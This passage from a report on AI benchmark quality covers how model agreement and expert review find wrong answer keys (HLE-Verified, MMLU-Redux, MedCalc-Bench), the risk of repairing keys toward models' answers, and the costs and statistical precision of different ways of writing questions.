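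Land and Bikel describe another possibility, in which weak models answer almost at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. In the invented question about final zeros, for example, several models might choose 31 without having seen the question. Land and Bikel therefore call their flagged items "a review queue and not a relabeling".

An expert can separate these cases by solving the problem and then reading the models' reasoning. Changing the numbers in the question also helps, because a model that has memorised a solution may repeat the old result.

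The signal disappears when the key comes from the faulty website, because the models then agree with it. Models can also agree with a wrong key after a benchmark is published, if they learn its keys in training. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, the models did at least as well on the faulty questions in formal logic and professional law as on the sound ones, which may be a sign of memorisation. It is therefore better to look for errors before publishing the answers.

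### HLE-Verified

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, used both experts and models to produce HLE-Verified, a revision of HLE. Outside experts first judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models then made eight attempts at each question, and software compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own reviewers considered the experts' judgments and the models' results, and accepted an item unchanged only if they found no problem with the question or the answer. Of the 2,500 items, 668 passed.

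For items that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed corrections to the question, then the solution, then the answer. Models could also suggest repairs. Alibaba's reviewers chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items.

The other 689 questions remained uncertain. Some needed rarer expertise or had divided the experts. Alibaba also limited its repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a good question in the humanities could end up in this group.

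Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns of the table cover only items whose question or answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
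| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7–10 points overall and 30–40 points on the changed questions, although DeepSeek gained 11.5 points overall. The revision raised every model's score, but no model overtook another.

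Not all of the 1,143 revised items had wrong keys, because some revisions corrected only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score. The table can be used to estimate how many revisions affected the question or answer. For five of the seven models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If the scores on the other questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text-only questions must have changed, compared with the 46% of all items labelled "revised".

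A question that was changed may still have had a correct answer key. In computer science, about 95% of the recorded faults in question texts were errors of notation or terminology. Faults in the answers were more serious, and the share that were plainly incorrect answers ranged from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Alibaba therefore probably found wrong keys in fewer than 26% of the text-only questions, not counting any among the uncertain items.

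Alibaba also had an interest in the results, because it was revising a test on which its own models compete. The scores show no sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did. Alibaba published its correction records, so outsiders can check individual changes.

### Can models recognise errors on their own?

People made the final decisions in HLE-Verified, but *Are We Done with MMLU?* tested whether models could find faulty questions on their own. Fourteen experts first re-examined 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology sample, including an answer key that listed sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

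GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which were among the best models available in 2024, then labelled each question "ok" or "not ok". Without outside sources, each model found less than half of the faulty questions. Claude 3 Opus found 84% when it also received relevant passages from a collection of web pages. But its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty questions that were flagged with the share of flagged questions that were faulty, was only 28 out of 100. This implies that only about one in six flagged questions was faulty. Experts who checked just the flagged questions would still have had to read over 40% of the full set.

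Later models did better, though often on easier tasks. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, and report that it identified faulty ones with 98% precision. About 30 of the questions were faulty, but 28 of those had grading problems like the one with "$7.00" and only one had a wrong key, so the result is little evidence that o1 can find wrong keys. *BenchMarker* found that GPT-5 agreed with people about writing flaws more often than an earlier specialised tool did, but a well-written question can still have a wrong key.

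The best evidence about wrong answer keys comes from medicine. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts used for the original keys.

First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the existing keys and their derivations. Then it recalculated every answer in the test set from the notes, using web search and a program for arithmetic, without seeing the original key. It could also reply that the notes lacked the necessary information. It ran five separate times on each question, and a new answer counted only if at least four runs agreed. Ye and colleagues concluded that at least 27% of the original test keys were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

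Three physicians then examined 50 of the questions on which the old and new answers differed most, without seeing either answer. Their results matched the new answers 74% of the time and the original ones 20% of the time. Gemini was therefore much more reliable than the old keys on these questions, but a benchmark maker who adopted its answers would have got about 13 of the 50 wrong. The sample was small, and some of those 13 may have been the physicians' mistakes, since only one physician examined each question.

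### Moving the answers closer to the models

Model-assisted repair is partly circular. Experts examine the questions that models flag, and they may then see the models' answers and find them persuasive. If the experts change the answer keys to match, the models' scores rise, which can look like proof that the repair was good.

An invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong answer keys, shows how this could go wrong. The models give the right answer on 60 of those 100 questions and the same wrong answer as the key on the other 40. On another 50 questions, the key is correct but the models all make the same error. Experts examine the 110 questions on which the models disagree with the key. They correct all 60 wrong keys, but they also wrongly accept the models' answer on 10 of the 50 questions with correct keys.

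| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that cost the models points | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong keys that give the models points | 40 | 50 |
| All wrong keys | 100 | 50 |
| Error in the models' scores | 2 points too low | 5 points too high |

The repair halves the number of wrong keys but makes the scores less accurate, because the remaining errors all favour the models. A better model that answered those 50 questions correctly would lose points for it. This is a particular problem for a benchmark like HLE, which is supposed to measure abilities that current models lack.

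To reduce this risk, HLE-Verified did not treat agreement among models as proof and left the final decisions to human experts. But the models that proposed repairs received earlier models' answers in their instructions, and the reviewers could use those proposals. The higher scores after the revision are therefore weak evidence that the new answer keys are right.

One of their corrections, to a question about speculative decoding, shows the difficulty. In this technique, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips can produce small numerical differences between the two calculations. The new answer is exactly 1, because the draft is accepted with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft) and the two probabilities are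 equal in theory.

The new answer is right if the question is about the algorithm. But if it is about a program running on real hardware, the original author may have known something that the textbook formula leaves out. Zhai and colleagues think the original answer confuses theory with engineering. An expert who had already seen several models answer "exactly 1" would find it easy to agree.

Other corrections are safer because anyone with the relevant formula can check them, whether a model or a person noticed the mistake. In a physics question about excitons, bound pairs of charges in a material, the original solution gave a negative value for an energy that has to be positive, and the corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts. In a flat material, dividing that value by (n − ½)² gives the binding energy at level n, which is 2 electronvolts at the first level and 0.08 at the third. Both results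 match the revised solution.

The medical study is also evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The physicians had not seen Gemini's answers, yet they agreed with most of them. Correcting a benchmark towards a model's answers can therefore make it more accurate, at least when the task is to apply published rules to a patient's notes. This is less clear for an unpublished result in chemistry.

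### Blind review and unflagged questions

The most useful precaution is to have experts write their own answer before they see the key or a model's answer. They can then compare all three and read the arguments. If they still can't tell which answer is right, they should mark the question as uncertain or remove it.

Experts also need to check a random sample of unflagged questions, because blind review can't catch errors in questions that nobody examines, such as the 40 in the example on which the models shared the key's mistake. There is reason to expect such errors, since Truong and colleagues' method led an expert to 16 faulty GSM8K questions that an earlier model-assisted audit had missed. If experts check 300 unflagged questions and find no errors, the error rate among the rest is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Mixing these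 questions with the flagged ones, without telling the experts which are which, also keeps them from assuming that every question is faulty.

Truong and colleagues recommend using models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel found that removing GPT-5.4 from their 114 models hardly changed which items looked suspicious, but this can't rule out a mistake that most of the models share. A benchmark maker can report scores under both the original and repaired answer keys, so readers can see how much of a model's improvement comes from the repairs.

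## What each arrangement costs

Published prices for benchmark questions range from 76 cents for a SciQ item to $7,500 for a problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different jobs, and most exclude the organisers' time.

### What the published prices pay for

HLE's prize pool comes to $200 per public question by Epoch AI's figures, although most of the questions won nothing. The $200 excludes staff, reviewers and the fees for running the models. The first review round gave each of about 13,000 submissions one to three short reviews, which took between 650 and 3,250 hours in total. At an assumed $50 an hour, this would add $13 to $65 per public question.

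The contributors' unpaid time was probably worth more than the prizes. If each of the 70,000 logged attempts took 15 minutes, contributors spent seven hours per public question, which would cost $350 at the same rate of $50 an hour. Co-authorship of a well-known paper made up for much of this. An organiser who can't offer that would have to pay contributors more.

If Epoch AI paid $7,500 for each of the 50 original Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, it spent $375,000. That is about $8,700 for each problem that survived the later review, or $12,100 for each of the 31 that needed no correction.

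At the low end of the scale, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, paid undergraduates about $1.40 per question for a project called Self-Challenge, in which GPT-4 wrote the questions. GPT-4 first looked at 189 questions it had got wrong and described what they had in common. After two rounds of human feedback, eight patterns remained, such as counting letters or asking about something that doesn't exist. GPT-4 then wrote 2,400 new questions to fit these patterns, and the researchers kept 1,835.

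Four students produced the answer key by checking GPT-4's answer to each question and correcting it if necessary. They could use search engines and grammar software. One question asked how many words in a sentence about the ice hockey player Henrik Lundqvist end in "s". GPT-4 correctly answered three but listed "Lundqvist" as one of them, so the students had to mark the response as incorrect. A careful student can answer such a question in a minute, but couldn't answer many HLE questions however much they were paid.

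Even this simple work needed supervision. The students practised on 20 questions and then had to score at least 90% on a test; one of five candidates failed. The researchers reviewed a tenth of each student's work, and a student with more than 5% unsatisfactory answers had to redo everything. The students' first answers agreed with the final key 96.7% of the time. The $1.40 doesn't include the researchers' time for training, testing and review.

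*MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search for text and images, paid annotators to work on questions in their own academic subject. The base rate was $7 an hour, comparable to a teaching assistant's pay at their universities. Annotators saw a question with its answer and a model's explanation, and first judged whether the answer was correct. They spent an average of 10 minutes on each question, and a second person spent four minutes validating the result, far less than SuperGPQA's experts spent on a suspicious question.

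ExpertQA paid experts $15 an hour to write questions and judge models' answers. Malaviya and colleagues report that judging took 13.83 minutes per answer. The experts rated each sentence for accuracy and evidence and then revised it. Answers averaged almost six sentences, so the experts spent less than two and a half minutes on each, which is not much time to check a medical or legal claim.

Gill and colleagues describe language models as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than crowdsourcing for building their versions of DROP and CondaQA. But they still paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, because they wanted three per question. They paid another $256 to the researchers who compared the model's work with the originals. Neither sum includes the work of a team member who judged 421 questions and 926 edited passages or questions while refining the prompts.

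The table gives approximate payments per item, using the average times where a project paid by the hour.

| Project | What the money bought | Payment per item |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Writing from a textbook paragraph, a quick check and distractors | $0.76 |
| Self-Challenge | Checking a model's answer and writing the key | $1.40 |
| MRMR | Annotating an existing question and validating the result | $1.63 |
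| ExpertQA | Judging and revising a model's answer | $3.46 |
| New versions of DROP and CondaQA | Three human answers to a model-written question | $4.21 |
| Nangia trial, expert feedback | Writing a reading question, with feedback | $4.23 |
| HLE | Prizes for original questions | $200 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | An original research-level problem | $7,500 |

None of the cheap projects paid anyone to write an original question at the limits of a field and establish its answer.

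### The cost of an accepted item

A benchmark maker pays for rejected drafts as well as accepted ones. If every draft costs w to write and c to check, and a share y of the drafts survives, then the cost per accepted item is

(w + c) / y.

The yield, y, is the share of drafted questions that pass review. In the early SuperGPQA batches, 37% passed expert review, so each accepted question cost as much as 2.7 drafts.

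Self-Challenge shows how the price per question depends on which questions are kept. GPT-4 answered 45% of the 1,835 questions correctly. Keeping only those it failed would have left about 1,010 and raised the price of checking from $1.40 to $2.54 per question kept.

Now consider three invented cases in which an expert charges $50 to check a draft. Crowd annotators write drafts for $5 each, and 10% survive. Experts charge $100 and 60% survive, while a language model charges 10 cents and 20% survive. The costs per accepted item are

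- crowd: (5 + 50) / 0.10 = $550
- expert: (100 + 50) / 0.60 = $250
- model: (0.10 + 50) / 0.20 = $250.50.

The expert's drafts cost a thousand times as much as the model's, but accepted questions cost almost the same from either source. Nearly all the money spent on the model's questions goes to checking five drafts for every one accepted.

Small changes in yield can therefore change how the arrangements rank on price. If 30% of the model's drafts survive, its price falls to $167, and if only 10% do, it rises to $501. The crowd would need a yield of 22% to match the expert. Experts may also do better than the formula implies, because a rejected draft can often be repaired. If half of the expert's rejected drafts can be saved for $60 each, including a second check, the expert's yield rises to 80% and the price falls to $202.50.

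The price of a check matters just as much, so the next table keeps the same yields but varies that price. In the last column, each draft first goes through a $1 screen that removes three quarters of the bad drafts and a tenth of the good. Only the remaining drafts go to the $50 expert check.

| Writer | $5 check | $50 check | $200 check | $1 screen, then $50 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | $100 | $550 | $2,050 | $242 |
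| Expert | $175 | $250 | $500 | $246 |
| Model | $25.50 | $250.50 | $1,000.50 | $112 |

Buying many poor drafts and throwing most of them away makes sense when checking is cheap, but it is better to pay for good drafts when checking is expensive, as it is for research-level questions. The screen helps the crowd and the model most because they produce more bad drafts. With the screen, the crowd costs slightly less than the expert.

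Whether a cheap screen exists depends on what is wrong with the drafts. A difficulty filter can cheaply remove easy questions, but not questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that of every 100 model-written drafts, 20 are good, 60 are too easy and 20 have wrong keys. A filter that costs $1 per draft and removes only the easy ones, catching all of them, lowers the cost per good item from $250.50 to $105.50. If instead 20 are too easy and 60 have wrong keys, the same filter lowers the cost only to $205.50.

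### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts accepted items, some of which may be wrong. In the three cases above, the checker caught every bad draft. Suppose it still accepts all the good drafts but misses 5% of the bad ones.

| Writer | Apparent yield | Apparent cost per item | Share of accepted items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 14.5% | $379 | 31% |
| Expert | 62% | $242 | 3% |
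| Model | 24% | $209 | 17% |

The less careful check makes every source look cheaper, because the bad questions it misses are counted as accepted. With this check, the model appears to be the best value, although one in six of its accepted questions is bad. A benchmark maker comparing prices should therefore have someone audit a sample of the accepted questions from each source.

Missed errors also cost money later. At $50 a question, checking all 2,500 public HLE questions once would cost $125,000, a quarter of the original prize pool, not including repairs. The errors also affect other people, who may have published scores based on the faulty answer keys or copied the questions into their own benchmarks.

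An average price also hides differences between subjects. If 60% of experts' drafts are accepted in algebra and 10% in Biblical Hebrew, an accepted question costs $250 in algebra and $1,500 in Hebrew. A benchmark maker who tries to keep the average down will end up with many algebra questions.

Finally, there may not be enough people who can do the checking. To get 1,000 accepted questions in the original example, checkers must review 10,000 crowd drafts, 5,000 model drafts or 1,667 expert drafts. At half an hour each, that is 5,000, 2,500 or 833 hours. If a field has ten suitable checkers who can each spare five hours a week, checking will take 100 weeks for the crowd's drafts, 50 for the model's and 17 for the experts'. The expert and the model cost the same per question, but checking the model's drafts takes three times as long. Raising the fee may persuade people to work longer, but it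 can't quickly produce more specialists in a small field.

### Many questions or hard ones

With a fixed budget, a benchmark maker can buy many rewritten textbook problems or a few hundred original ones. The larger set measures a model's score more precisely. If n questions are a random sample of all the questions of their kind, and a model answers a share p of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

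1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that gets half the questions right, this gives the following margins.

| Question set | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0.6 points |
| HLE, public set | 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | 295 | 5.7 points |
| SuperGPQA, one subfield of the minimum size | 50 | 13.9 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 43 | 14.9 points |

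Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With $75,000, a benchmark maker could buy 300 original questions at $250 each, for a margin of 5.7 points, or 7,500 rewritten ones at an assumed $10 each, for a margin of 1.1 points. SuperGPQA has many questions in total, but its score for a single subfield, such as dance or military science, is much less certain than its overall score.

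Even HLE is too small to separate models with similar scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, 0.6 points behind Claude Fable 5. That gap would be 15 questions out of 2,500. If exactly one of the two models was right on about 250 questions, two equally good models would differ by at least 15 questions about a third of the time.

Adding more questions does not reduce the error caused by wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys in a large benchmark are wrong, a very strong model can score up to five points too low, which is eight times SuperGPQA's margin of error. A small set is much cheaper to check. At $50 per question for each check, checking 300 questions three times would cost $45,000, while checking every SuperGPQA question once would cost $1.3 million.

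Original questions also leave more room for improvement at the start. OpenAI's o3-mini got over half of SuperGPQA's easy and hard items right, but far fewer of HLE's text questions. This advantage lasted only about a year and a half, by which time the best HLE scores had reached o3-mini's initial level on SuperGPQA. The remaining room on HLE is also smaller than it looks, because disputed answers may account for a third of Claude Fable 5's failures.

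FrontierMath's Tier 4 cost more, at $7,500 a problem, and stopped being useful sooner, within a few years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98%, which leaves about one problem unsolved. Some of the rise since GPT-5 Pro's early results probably came from the corrections.

A broad benchmark can remain informative at high scores if its answer keys are good. If two strong models answer the same 85% of SuperGPQA's items correctly and miss the same 5%, they differ on the other 10%, or about 2,650 items, which is more than all of HLE. A 300-question set with the same pattern would have only 30 such items. But everyone who tests a model on the broad set has to pay more. At an assumed 10 cents per answer, one run costs about $2,650 on SuperGPQA and $30 on 300 questions.

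The owner of a small benchmark can replace questions that have become too easy, as HLE's organisers have begun to do, but replacements get more expensive as models improve. In the invented expert case, 60 new questions would cost $15,000 if 60% of the drafts are kept. If better models solve so many drafts that only 20% are kept, 60 questions would cost $45,000, even if the experts charge the same and write just as well.
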